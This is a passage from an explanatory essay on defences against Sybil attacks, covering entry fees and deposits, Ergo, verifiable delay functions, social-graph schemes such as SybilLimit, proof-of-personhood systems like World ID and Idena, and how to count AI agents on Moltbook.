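| $12 once | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| $1 a month | $50 | $600 | $6,000 |
| $300 deposit, refunded | $50 | $600 | $6,000 |
| $300 deposit, forfeited at the end | $15,050 | $15,600 | $21,000 |

The one-time fee best deters a brief attack if the attacker can get its deposits back, but it favours whoever stays longest. An honest member who leaves after three months pays $4 a month, whereas an attacker who stays for ten years pays 10 cents a month per identity. The attacker can also buy identities gradually. *SybilControl* (2012) points out that a cost on joining limits how fast an attacker can acquire identities, while a recurring cost limits how many it can keep.

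The deposit requires the attacker to raise $15,000, but it is a much stronger deterrent if somebody can confiscate it. Friedman and Resnick note that a central authority would have to decide when to confiscate it. Ethereum can slash deposits without a central authority because conflicting votes prove the offence. Holding 50 keys leaves no such proof, so an attacker who outvotes everyone else without casting conflicting votes would get the deposits back.

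Honest members together pay more than the attacker does, unless the attacker forfeits its deposits. If each identity costs $1 a month, the 100 honest members pay $100 a month to keep out an attacker who would have to pay $50, and they pay it even if nobody attacks.

### A price that rises during an attack

Honest members can use fewer resources if the amount required for each identity depends on how many are trying to join. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, propose a system called Ergo based on resource burning, in which participants prove they have used up a resource such as computing time or bandwidth. More work in Ergo earns more identities, each with equal influence, whereas in mining it directly increases a participant's influence.

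1. Ergo estimates how often honest members join, based on how long it takes for much of the membership to change.
2. A newcomer solves a puzzle that costs 1 unit of work, plus 1 for each identity that has joined recently. "Recently" means within the average time between honest arrivals.
3. Once the number of joins and departures reaches one eleventh of the membership, every member has to solve a one-unit puzzle at the same time. Ergo removes any identity that fails.

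Normally, joining costs only a few units. If an attacker adds 100 identities between two honest arrivals, it pays 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units, and an honest newcomer who arrives just afterwards pays 101.

The simultaneous test limits how many identities attackers can keep. Ergo assumes that attackers have at most one eighteenth of the resource, so in a network of 1,000 they can keep about 56 identities. They can add at most 91 more before the next test, which brings their share to about 13 percent. Gupta and colleagues prove that this share always stays below one sixth.

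To see what this costs, let J be the number of honest members who join per second, N the total number of joins per second, and T the attacker's spending per second. During a large attack, nearly all the joins are the attacker's, so at an entry price p it spends about T = pN. Honest newcomers spend pJ to get in. Honest members also spend an amount roughly proportional to N on the tests, because more joins mean more frequent tests. Ergo sets p at about N/J, which makes both costs proportional to N, and N is then √(TJ). Gupta and colleagues' full bound on honest spending is

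O(√(T(J + 1)) + J)

if honest members come and go steadily. The O means "at most this, up to a constant factor". If an attacker spends 100 times as much, honest members spend only about ten times as much. When nobody attacks, they pay only in proportion to the number of honest arrivals. With a fixed entry price of 1 unit and the same tests, the bound would be O(T + J), so honest spending could grow as fast as the attacker's.

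### Why no other entry price does much better

Suppose one honest member joins per second and the attacker spends 10,000 units per second. Ignoring constant factors, the costs to honest members are:

| Entry price | Attacker's joins per second | Honest spending on entry | Honest spending on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

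If joining takes few resources, an attacker can force frequent tests, but if it takes many, honest newcomers suffer. In *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019), Gupta, Saia and Young use this tradeoff to prove that honest members must spend resources at a rate at least on the order of √(TJ) + J, where T is the attacker's spending rate and J is the rate at which honest members join. In the proof, the attacker adds identities at a steady rate and lets them drop out at each test.

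The lower bound applies to systems where the resources required to join depend only on how fast honest and dishonest identities join, and which make every member spend resources again after a fixed fraction of the membership has changed. A system that could safely avoid testing everyone might do better, though Gupta and colleagues find it hard to imagine one.

Newcomers can face a high price even when total spending is low. In the example, each honest newcomer pays about 100 units, which would rise to about 1,000 if the attacker spent a million units per second. An attacker could therefore use Ergo to keep honest people out, even without gaining enough identities to outvote the members.

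### Assumptions about honest members

Ergo can't tell honest newcomers from false ones, so its estimate of the honest joining rate depends on honest people joining and leaving fairly steadily. Gupta and colleagues divide time into epochs, each of which ends when the honest membership has changed by three quarters. They assume that the honest joining rate changes by at most a factor of α from one epoch to the next, and that the number of honest joins in any period within an epoch is within a factor of β of what the average rate would give.

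Ergo runs without being given α or β, but its cost bound includes the factor α⁶β⁴. Gupta and colleagues (2019) simulated people downloading a version of Linux through BitTorrent and found variations of up to a factor of 5 between epochs and 8 within them. With these values for α and β, that factor is 64 million, so the theorem guarantees little for such a network.

In simulations of four networks, including Bitcoin and BitTorrent, honest participants' spending under Ergo grew with the square root of the attacker's, as predicted. It was up to about 100 times lower than under earlier defences. Adding a classifier that correctly classified 98 percent of newcomers reduced it further, to as little as a thousandth of what it was under those defences.

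Ergo also needs a single server or a random committee to run it, but for a network of 10,000 members, the proof requires a committee larger than the whole network. The puzzles also require closely synchronised clocks, so that slow messages don't make honest members fail them.

### Paying again for every identity in every period

A system can require ongoing participation instead of a recurring payment. *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (2026) shows that if an attacker can answer for at most τ identities per period through each channel it controls, it needs at least s/τ channels to hold s identities. Keeping τ small is difficult. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) found that one laptop core could keep about 80,000 identities active when each only had to sign a message every two seconds.

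Their alternative uses a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps have to happen one after another but whose result is quick to check.

1. At the start of each period, perhaps every hour, a public source publishes a new random number.
2. Each identity combines this number with its public key and the number of the period. The result determines its calculation, which takes about ten seconds on the slowest supported device.
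3. It signs the answer and submits it to a public log before a deadline that is the same for everyone.

The random number stops attackers from doing the work in advance, and including the public key stops two identities from sharing an answer. The common deadline addresses Douceur's objection that one machine can pass tests for many identities in turn. If identities could choose their own deadlines within the hour, one processor could pass the test for 360 times as many of them.

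Maleki and colleagues prove that keeping m identities active for t periods costs at least

mt / A

times what an honest member pays for one period, where A is how many times faster the attacker's processors are than the slowest supported device. They estimate A at between 2 and 8 for ordinary processors and about 28 for a hypothetical specialised chip. For the hash puzzles used in mining, it would be about 3,500 for a graphics card and 65 million for a mining chip.

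In tests, calculating answers for 1,000 identities on one core took 970 times as long as for one, so doing them together saved almost no time. An attacker with eight cores never kept more than eight identities active in the same period. However, the proof that no shortcut exists covers only attackers who use the underlying mathematics in a restricted way.

The charge is very small in money. At the cheapest cloud price that Maleki and colleagues found, and with A at 7, the minimum monthly costs are:

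| Identities | Processor time alone | Cores needed at once | Renting the cores only when needed | Renting them all month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4.50 | 143 | $27 | $1,600 |
| 100,000 | $453 | 14,286 | $2,700 | $163,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $4,500 | 142,857 | $27,000 | $1.63 million |

Renting cores only when needed costs more than the processor time alone because cloud companies commonly bill for at least a minute. Maleki and colleagues argue that the number of cores needed at once is a stronger barrier than the price. But it is no barrier in a small network, where an attacker could hold the 50 identities in the earlier example with eight fast cores, which a single computer can provide. Against 10,000 honest members, the attacker would need about 714 cores to reach one third of the membership, which would cost roughly $140 a month if rented only when needed.

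Honest members have to keep doing the work even when nobody attacks, although ten seconds an hour uses less than one watt-hour a day. Maleki and colleagues didn't test phones. A phone three times slower than the slowest supported device would need 30 seconds, or the designers would have to accept a higher A. The system also relies on a random source that nobody can predict and a log without backdated entries.

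### Can a price deter the rich without excluding the poor?

Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters 100 times as much to poor members as to rich ones. If members stay for ten rounds on average, full cooperation is worth 10 points to each of them, so a poor member won't pay a fee worth more than 10 points. A fee high enough to stop a rich member from cheating and rejoining would be worth about 111 points to a poor member, so it would exclude poor members.

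If each identity carries a one-time fee, an honest member pays it once, while a Sybil attacker has to pay it many times. To make up a third of the members, the attacker needs half as many identities as there are honest members, so an attack costs more as the network grows. If taking over the network is worth $1 million, the fee has to exceed $20,000 to make an attack unprofitable when there are 100 honest members, but only $2 when there are a million.

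This works only if the amount an attacker could steal doesn't grow with the network. If an attacker could steal $100 per member, the fee would have to exceed $200 whatever the network's size, and few people would pay that to protect $100.

Ergo requires members to spend few resources in normal times, which helps poorer members unless they try to join during an attack. Delay functions reduce the advantage of buying faster machines, but a rich attacker can still buy more machines. A deposit costs honest members only the lost interest, but they have to raise the money first, so a refund does little to help someone who can't spare $300.

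Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one free identifier per community, with no replacements. An intermediary would check each applicant's real identity, then use a blind signature to sign the new identifier without seeing it. Poor people could join on the same terms as rich ones, but the intermediary would have to recognise anyone who applied twice.

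## Can social ties expose fake identities?

An attacker can obtain identities with money or computing power, but has to win real people's trust before they will vouch for those identities. Several defences therefore use data on who knows whom, which Douceur's model left out because its participants were strangers.

### Few links to the honest side

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) describes a network whose members have links to people they know well, such as colleagues or relatives, and trust not to launch a Sybil attack. Each linked pair shares a secret key, which they might exchange by phone. An attacker who tricks an honest member into trusting him gains one link to that member, however many identities he has. A link between an honest member and a Sybil identity is called an attack edge.

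Suppose Mallory creates 10,000 identities but tricks only 20 honest people into accepting one link each. He can link his identities to one another however he likes, but removing those 20 links would cut all 10,000 off from the honest members. Yu and colleagues argue that honest social networks rarely have such a bottleneck.

Searching for the bottleneck directly is impractical because it requires a map of the whole network and an enormous amount of computation. Finding the bottleneck also wouldn't show which side is fake, so the search has to start from an honest member. In SybilGuard, every honest member starts from itself.

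### Why trust has to start somewhere

Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities unless it gives everyone the same score. A reputation function scores members by their links. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on who the members are.

Suppose Ann has the highest score in a network of 100 members. Mallory creates 100 Sybil identities and links them in an exact copy of the network. The copy of Ann has the same pattern of links as Ann, so it must get the same score, and Mallory now controls an identity that ties for the highest score.

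The attack fails if Bob scores members by how much trust can flow to them along paths that start from him. No such path reaches Ann's double unless Mallory links it to his own original account. If he does, the double can't score higher than that account.

However, *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons et al., 2008) points out that under such schemes all of Mallory's identities can score as high as he does. A fault bound requires a limit on the number of these identities.

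### Random routes

SybilGuard gets this limit from random walks. A random walk goes from a member to a randomly chosen friend, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. After enough steps, its position hardly depends on where it started. The number of steps this takes is the network's mixing time, and a network is fast mixing if its mixing time grows only with the logarithm of its size.

With g attack edges and n honest members, a walk of l steps from a random honest member crosses an attack edge with probability at most gl/n. Short walks therefore usually stay among honest members.

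SybilGuard uses a special kind of walk called a random route. Each member randomly pairs its incoming links with its outgoing ones and keeps the pairing. If Alice pairs the link from Carol with the link to Dave, every route that reaches her from Carol continues to Dave. Members register their public keys along their routes, and a verifier accepts a newcomer if enough of the verifier's routes meet the newcomer's. In a fast-mixing network of n members, two honest routes probably meet if each is about √n × log n steps long.

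Mallory's routes must cross an attack edge to meet a verifier's route on the honest side. Because of the fixed pairings, all routes that cross the same edge follow the same path from there and differ only in how many steps they have left. There are at most l such routes, each with one key, so a verifier accepts at most l Sybil identities per attack edge. In a simulated network of a million members, l was 1,906.

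SybilLimit replaces these long routes with many short ones. In the same network, each member uses 10,000 routes of ten steps, and only the last link of each route counts. A verifier accepts a newcomer if one of the newcomer's routes ends on the same link as one of the verifier's routes and the newcomer's key is registered there. Because the routes are short, Mallory can register keys in far fewer places.

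A few of the verifier's 10,000 routes will still enter Mallory's side, where he can claim that any identity is registered. SybilLimit therefore caps how many new identities each route can admit, based on the average across all routes.

For a million honest members, a verifier accepts roughly this many Sybil identities per attack edge:

| Attack edges | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
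| 15,000 to 100,000 | no limit | 10 |

Suppose Mallory has 100 attack edges. SybilGuard would let in up to 190,600 Sybil identities, about 16 percent of the total, while SybilLimit would let in about 1,000, or 0.1 percent. Reaching one third of the total would take 500,000 Sybil identities, which requires 263 attack edges under SybilGuard but about 50,000 under SybilLimit.

SybilLimit protects small networks much less. In tests on networks of 100 members, it still accepted 10 to 20 Sybil identities per attack edge. Mallory could therefore befriend three to five people and get the 50 keys he needs to break a one-third fault bound.

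No scheme based only on mixing time can do much better than SybilLimit. Mallory can attach a few identities to each attack edge, and the network will still mix about as fast as an honest one of the same size. Yu and colleagues prove that any such scheme must accept at least a constant number of Sybil identities per attack edge. SybilLimit accepts a number that grows with log n, so it is within a factor of about log n of the best possible.

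### Do real social networks mix fast?

Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and on DBLP, a database of computer science papers in which co-authors count as friends. They found that routes of 10 to 15 steps were enough, but they had first removed members with fewer than five links and hadn't measured mixing time directly.

In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), Mohaisen, Yun and Kim calculated how many steps a walk from the worst starting point needs before its distance from the long-run distribution falls to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The walk needed at least 100 to 400 steps for DBLP, YouTube and Facebook, and 1,500 to 2,500 for LiveJournal. SybilLimit's proofs require a far smaller distance, about 1/n.

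Random walks from most members mixed faster than the worst case, though usually still more slowly than SybilLimit assumed. Removing poorly connected members also sped up mixing, but it shrank DBLP from 614,981 people to 145,497, excluding about three quarters of the honest users the defence was meant to serve.

Longer routes would include more honest people, but they would also let in more Sybil identities. Mohaisen and colleagues estimate that the number of Sybil identities accepted per attack edge is about equal to the number of steps in the route. With routes of 200 steps, Mallory would need about 2,500 attack edges, instead of 50,000, for Sybil identities to make up one third of a network with a million honest members.

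Networks with the most trustworthy links tend to mix slowly. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) summarises Mohaisen and colleagues' explanation that networks based on real acquaintance, such as DBLP, mix slowly in the worst case but quickly on average, while networks such as Facebook, where people can link to someone they hardly know, mix faster. Designers therefore have to choose between links that are hard to fake and a network that suits the algorithm.

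### Honest strangers look like Sybil identities

Slow mixing usually means that a network consists of close-knit communities with few links between them. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two other schemes, and found that all four in effect rank members by how well connected they are to a trusted member, then set a cutoff in the ranking.

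In a test network with two honest communities of 256 members each, the schemes ranked nearly the same 256 members highest, mostly from the trusted member's own community. Their rankings within each community differed much more. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities detected Sybil identities about as well as the specialised schemes.

Viswanath and colleagues then used 40 links to attach 256 Sybil identities to a network of 512 honest members. They gradually rearranged the honest members' links until only five joined the two halves of the honest network. By then, the schemes could hardly tell Sybil identities from honest members. The Sybil identities had more links to the trusted member's half than the other honest half did.

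The same pattern held across eight real networks, where the schemes tended to be less accurate when communities were stronger (a correlation of −0.81). Attackers did even better if they could choose whom to befriend. In a Facebook network of graduate students at Rice University, Sybil identities with links close to the trusted member ranked above honest students, so the schemes did worse than random guessing.

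### Trusting a neighbourhood

Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, in *SoK* (2013), concluded that social ties aren't enough to identify nearly all the honest members of a large network. They still considered the structure of links useful, because some of its features are hard to fake. An attacker can give fake members the usual mix of many and few connections without linking any of them to honest members, but needs many such links to hide the bottleneck between the two groups.

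In one proposal, each member makes a list of trustworthy identities in its own part of the network. A random walk starts from the member and, at every step, has a fixed chance of jumping back to it. The list ranks identities by how often the walk visits them relative to their number of links. If random walks mix quickly within the member's community and the community has few links to the outside, then for most starting members the top of the list consists almost entirely of honest people from that community.

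The choice of algorithm matters a great deal. Alvisi and colleagues show that two attack edges can defeat the community-finding algorithm that Viswanath and colleagues tested. Mallory arranges his identities in a line, links each to the two before it and the two after it, and connects the first two to an honest member. The algorithm then admits the whole line, however long.

A personal list might help someone choose where to store backups, but it can't replace the membership list in an agreement protocol. Quorums overlap only if everyone counts the same members, and people in different communities would have different lists.

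### Fake accounts that don't cluster

All these schemes depend on Sybil identities being connected mostly to one another. Yang and colleagues studied fake accounts on Renren, then China's largest social network, and found that most had links to real users and few or none to other fakes, so there was no separate fake region to cut off. SybilLimit's guarantee allows about ten Sybil identities per attack edge, so it offers no protection against fake accounts that are each linked to a real user.

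Attackers can link fake accounts to honest ones because many people accept requests from strangers. *SybilFrame* (2015) notes that some Twitter users follow back anyone who follows them, either to gain influence or out of courtesy. It concludes that honest and fake accounts may be hard to separate on networks like this.

Link patterns can still help a company decide which accounts to investigate. SybilRank, a later scheme, spreads trust from several accounts known to be genuine and ranks the other accounts by how much trust reaches them. Cao and colleagues reported in 2012 that, on the Spanish social network Tuenti, about 90 percent of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. Among accounts that staff inspected because of user reports, the figure was about 5 percent. But *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) points out that SybilRank, too, relies on genuine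 users refusing to interact with unknown accounts.

Platforms can also look at behaviour. Yang and colleagues detected fake accounts on Renren partly from how often they sent friend requests and how many people accepted. Viswanath and colleagues suggest giving more weight to links between people who regularly exchange messages, since users who accept any request usually talk to only a few of their contacts. Alvisi and colleagues recommend using simple checks to catch crude attacks before applying more sophisticated ones.

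### What AI does to the price of a friend

The strength of these defences depends on how hard it is for an attacker to form links with honest users. Alvisi and colleagues tested SybilLimit on a Facebook network of about 41,000 people and 633,000 links. It worked well when there were 1 percent as many attack edges as honest links, or about one for every six people, but its accuracy fell quickly above that level.

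AI systems can now converse well enough that they might persuade someone to accept a social link. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with both a person and an AI system, then decide which was human. Participants judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. The experiment didn't measure how many people would accept a friend request from an AI-run account or come to trust it.

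Even if AI accounts were no more persuasive than human scammers, they could make links much cheaper. If winning a link takes an hour of conversation and human labour costs $5 an hour, the 50,000 attack edges in the SybilLimit example would cost $250,000. If an AI system could have the same conversations for 5 cents each, the total would fall to $2,500. The system could also hold thousands of conversations at once, which would undermine Viswanath and colleagues' suggestion of giving more weight to links between people who exchange messages.

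Requiring friends to meet in person before they link their accounts would keep links hard for an attacker to obtain, since the meetings can't be automated. But people would have fewer links, mostly within their own communities, which would make it harder for the schemes to identify honest people elsewhere.

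## Can each person be given exactly one credential?

Friedman and Resnick suggested giving everyone one free identifier instead of charging for identities. Computer scientists now call this approach proof of personhood. It requires someone to notice when a person applies twice. In *Proof-of-Personhood* (2017), Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues proposed it as a basis for cryptocurrencies, objecting that proof of work wastes electricity and that large stakeholders might monopolise proof of stake.

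Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a version for the wider internet in *Personhood credentials* because they expected AI to make fake accounts cheaper and more convincing. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who that person is. A website could use it to limit each person to one account, or to keep out someone it has banned.

### Two conflicting requirements

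Adler and colleagues propose that an issuer give each person at most one credential. They also require that nobody be able to trace what holders do with their credentials, even if the issuer and all the websites combine their records.

These requirements conflict because an issuer can't recognise a second application unless it remembers something about the first. A single issuer that recognised everybody would also have a lot of power. Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several competing issuers, each giving a person at most one credential.

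Accepting credentials from several issuers weakens the limit of one per person, because an attacker can get one from each. Suppose a network accepts credentials from five issuers, and its 100 honest members use one each. Ten attackers with five credentials each hold 50 of the 150 identities, enough to break a one-third fault bound, although they are only 10 of the 110 people.

### A different pseudonym for every service

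Cryptography can reduce the conflict by letting a website recognise a returning credential without learning whose it is. One version works as follows:

1. Alice applies with her passport. The issuer checks that nobody has already used its number to get a credential, then marks the number as used.
2. Alice's phone creates a secret key, k, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys but doesn't record whose it is.
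3. When Alice joins a forum, her phone calculates a number called a nullifier, for example N = H(k, forum), where H is a hash function.
4. The phone sends N to the forum with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that N comes from the forum's name and a secret key that matches some public key on the list.
5. The forum checks the proof and looks for N among the nullifiers it has stored. If N is there, Alice already has an account.

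If Alice tries to register twice, her phone produces the same N both times, and the proof stops her from making up a different number. On a dating site, her nullifier would be H(k, dating site). Nobody without k can tell that this number and N belong to the same person. To allow three accounts per person, the forum could accept H(k, forum, j) with a proof that j is 1, 2 or 3.

The nullifier has to depend on the secret key. If it depended only on the public key, anyone could calculate the nullifier for every key on the list and see which one matched Alice's account.

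This protects only the credential. Websites can still track Alice through her browser, and the issuer may be able to work out which key is hers if nobody else enrolled around the same time.

Lost credentials are harder to deal with. If Alice loses her phone, an issuer that doesn't know which key is hers can't cancel her credential. Giving her a new credential could leave two in use, but refusing would lock her out. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire quickly, so that a lost one soon stops working. But if each renewal came with a new secret key, the user's nullifiers would change too, and a banned user could return after every renewal.

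### Puzzles that only humans can solve

Websites have long tried to exclude bots with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as reading distorted letters. Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI systems could solve CAPTCHAs, which were no longer a reliable defence by themselves. Bots could also send the puzzles to paid human workers for a fraction of a cent each.

CoinDesk argues that computers will eventually learn to solve any CAPTCHA because computers generate them. This doesn't follow for puzzles in general, since a computer can easily multiply two large primes, but no known method can factor the product in a reasonable time. However, a CAPTCHA also has to be easy for ordinary people, which leaves far fewer possibilities as AI improves.

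Even a CAPTCHA that no machine could solve wouldn't limit each person to one account, because one person could solve several in a row. Douceur's Lemma 2 describes the same problem for tests of computing power.

Other remote checks are also becoming less reliable. Adler and colleagues note that AI can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driver's licence, or a convincing face on a video call. They therefore recommend that enrolment rely at some point on an offline event, such as a visit to a passport office.

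### Four ways to find duplicates

An issuer can rely on government documents. Some passports contain a chip with government-signed data, which software can verify and turn into an anonymous credential. British Columbia already issues a similar credential. An issuer might also use the digital identity wallet that EU law requires every member state to offer. Whether the wallet can meet the privacy requirement depends on details such as how long each credential stays valid, since this can help others link a holder's activity.

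World ID, formerly Worldcoin, uses iris scans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and converts the iris pattern into a code, which the system compares with the codes of everyone already enrolled. *Not a Bot* (Leslie, 2026) describes people queuing at a San Francisco shop in May 2025 to look into an Orb.

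Comparing each newcomer with everybody else requires extraordinary accuracy. If two different people's codes match with probability p, a newcomer to a system with N members is wrongly rejected with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ Np

when Np is small. With six million members, keeping this below 1 percent requires a false match rate of less than one in 600 million. With eight billion, it would have to be below one in 800 billion.

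Pseudonym parties, which Bryan Ford helped to devise in 2008, rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. People gather in an enclosed area, the organisers close the entrances at a set time, and everyone receives one anonymous token on the way out. Other gatherings in the region take place at the same time. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), Ford argues that the right to take part in digital democracy shouldn't depend on proof of identity, which people can lose or have stolen.

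A project called Encointer has people meet in small random groups instead. This avoids large venues, but a small random group is more likely to have a colluding majority, which could vouch for people who weren't there.

Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, tests all its participants online at the same time. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) report that participants log on every one to three weeks and have two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle is a set of pictures, chosen by another participant, that tell a story in one order but make no sense in another. The researchers estimate from anecdotes that a few exceptional people can pass under two or three names.

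Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create fake accounts on Idena between August 2019 and May 2022. In August 2022 Idena added visual noise to its puzzle pictures to hinder AI. The reported bot failures predate today's AI models, so they are weak evidence that the puzzles would still work.

| Method | Who has to be trusted | Cost to an honest person | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | The state and the credential's issuer | Little for people who already have documents | All but about 850 million people have official identification |
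| World ID | The Orb's maker and operators | A visit to an Orb | 6 million sign-ups by July 2024 |
| Gatherings | Organisers and witnesses at every site | Repeated travel at fixed times | Experiments |
| Idena | Other participants, who create and judge the puzzles | 15 to 30 minutes per ceremony | 15,778 accounts at its peak in April 2022 |

### Idena's hired humans

Idena paid each verified person a reward in its own currency, and its designers tried to stop people from selling their accounts. The system locked 20 percent of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw this money, which also ended the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked losing the money to a seller who had kept a copy of the key.

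Some operators got around this by hiring people to take the tests. During the period studied, an account usually earned between $2 and $14 per ceremony. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated Indonesia's median wage at 72 cents an hour, so an operator paying that rate could hire someone for half an hour for about 36 cents and keep the rest of the account's earnings. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take part for payment in local currency.

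From March 2021, Idena let accounts join pools openly, so members could let an operator run the software for them without handing over their private keys. But Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts and found signs that the operators held the keys anyway. For example, many accounts made identical transactions at the same moment and sent their earnings to a single address.

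Transfers of money between pools suggested that these 31 pools had only 23 operators. In May 2022 those operators controlled at least 40 percent (roughly 6,000) of all accounts, although they made up less than 0.6 percent of the network's entities. Three of them controlled about 19 percent.

The transaction records can't show whether the account holders understood the arrangement. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that most were "puppets", because two of the largest operators admitted paying people and members made almost none of the complaints one would expect about a commercial service. Whether the members consented makes no difference to a fault bound, because an operator with the keys to 300 accounts can make them all vote the same way, even if 300 different people passed the test.

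Idena limited the damage by giving each pool a single vote. Pools with more than 15 accounts held about 61 percent of accounts but only 2.4 percent of the votes. An operator could have regained the lost votes by withdrawing its accounts from the pool and waiting for three ceremonies, but Ohlhaver and colleagues saw no operator do this, probably because pooling saved money.

### The market for World accounts

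World had similar problems. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese social media were offering World credentials obtained from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. One alleged price was $30. The reports don't show how many credentials the sellers sold.

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging such systems by what an attacker has to pay for a second, third or later credential. At $30 each, the 50 identities needed against 100 honest members would cost $1,500. Against a million honest members, an attacker would need 500,000, or $15 million if the purchases didn't drive up the price. Buying credentials costs far more than generating keys on a laptop, but an attacker who can pay can still hold more than one. Giving everyone a free credential also doesn't remove the advantage of wealth, because rich attackers can buy credentials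 from people who badly need $30.

World has planned to let people return to an Orb and replace their credentials, so buyers would risk losing what they had paid for. It has also proposed having the holder's phone check that the right person is using the credential, but acknowledges that it can't be sure a phone is running the correct software. Even if the software is correct, a hired person could pass the face check whenever the operator asked, just as Idena's workers took the tests themselves. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that making accounts hard to sell encourages attackers to rent people's cooperation instead. Gatherings have the same weakness, since an attacker can pay people to attend and hand over their tokens.

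Services can still help by limiting the number of accounts per credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can verify any number of accounts. If a forum allows one account per credential, an attacker needs another willing person for each additional account, and a banned credential can't be used there again. The same applies to credentials that people lend to AI agents.

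### Privacy, exclusion and concentrated power

According to Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*, World argued in a March 2026 white paper that proof of personhood protects people from surveillance because websites would no longer need invasive ways to distinguish them from bots. The company also argued that without proof of personhood, influence would concentrate among those who can afford bots, coordinated networks or purchased accounts.

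The privacy argument is plausible when the alternative is uploading a passport to every website, and Adler and colleagues make a similar one. The argument about concentrated influence is weaker because it depends on people being unable to buy verified accounts in large numbers, which the reports from 2023 cast doubt on. Biometric Update objects that the project would itself concentrate power in a company backed by a Silicon Valley billionaire. It contrasts World's approach with Phil Windley's argument that digital identity needs a publicly governed foundation, with clear rules on who can issue and revoke credentials.

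Several governments have restricted World's data collection, saying it violated local laws, though Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some had lifted their restrictions. An iris scan carries an unusual risk because people can't change their irises if the data leaks. World says it stores the code rather than the image unless users choose otherwise.

People without identity documents could lose access to services that require document-based credentials, and refugees may find it especially hard to obtain or keep a credential. A hostile government could also withhold credentials from dissidents. Even if credentials remained optional, readers might dismiss posts from people without them as the work of bots. Adler and colleagues recommend using credentials for additional features rather than basic access, and providing other ways to reach essential services.

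### Douceur's authority returns

Douceur concluded that a large network can't establish distinct identities without an authority. Designers of personhood schemes mostly accept this and choose which authority to trust. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) state that trusted authorities issue the credentials. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* criticises identity systems that claim to give people control but still depend on national identity offices and similar institutions for legitimacy.

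Idena came closest to avoiding a central authority, because it nearly met Douceur's conditions. Everyone took the test at the same time, and people differ much less in how many puzzles they can solve in two minutes than in how much computing power they own. But the test could show only that different people were present, and a few operators whom nobody had appointed came to control many of their accounts.

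An authority can also add keys to the list for people who don't exist. If it adds 50, outsiders can't distinguish them from 50 real enrolments, and the privacy rules mean that there may be no record of who owns each key. Auditors could inspect the enrolment process, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditors too. Gatherings are easier to check, because anyone in the room can compare the number of people with the number of tokens. They can do this only for their own room, so they still have to trust the witnesses everywhere else.

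## What should be counted when AI agents can be copied?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that humans were only supposed to watch, opened in January 2026. Within days it reported 1.5 million registered agents, which posted, commented and voted much as people do on Reddit.

*Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at the security company Wiz got into Moltbook's unprotected database, which listed about 17,000 owners with an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit registrations, so anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop. It also couldn't check that an agent was an AI system, and people could post as agents by sending an ordinary web request.

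According to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, Wiz researcher Gal Nagli wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single agent. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, puts Nagli's total at one million. Even the lower figure is a third of 1.5 million, enough to break a one-third fault bound if Moltbook's accounts had been voting.

These figures show that the number of accounts was a very poor guide to the number of people. The average of 88 agents per owner may not be typical, since ten owners with about 148,000 agents each and 16,990 with one each would produce the same average. If the 1.5 million included 500,000 of Nagli's test accounts, the average for everyone else was about 59. The number of people is also uncertain, because one person could have had several owner accounts.

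*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 Moltbook accounts, or 12 percent, ever posted or commented. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in a two-week sample. A limit on accounts per owner wouldn't have prevented this, because Moltbook also didn't limit how often each account could post.

### What each unit gets wrong

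A network of AI agents could count running instances, models, accounts, operators or principals. An operator runs the agents, sometimes for somebody else. For example, a travel company might run agents for thousands of customers, each of whom is a principal.

The firm that buys supplies with forty copies of an agent and eighty accounts would get a different total under each method:

| Unit | The firm's total | Why the total can mislead |
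|---|---|---|
| Instances | 40 | The firm can start more for the price of the computing time |
| Models | 1 | Competitors that use the same model would share the firm's place |
| Accounts | 80 | New accounts may cost nothing |
| Operators | 1 | If an outside company runs the agents, its other customers would share the firm's place |
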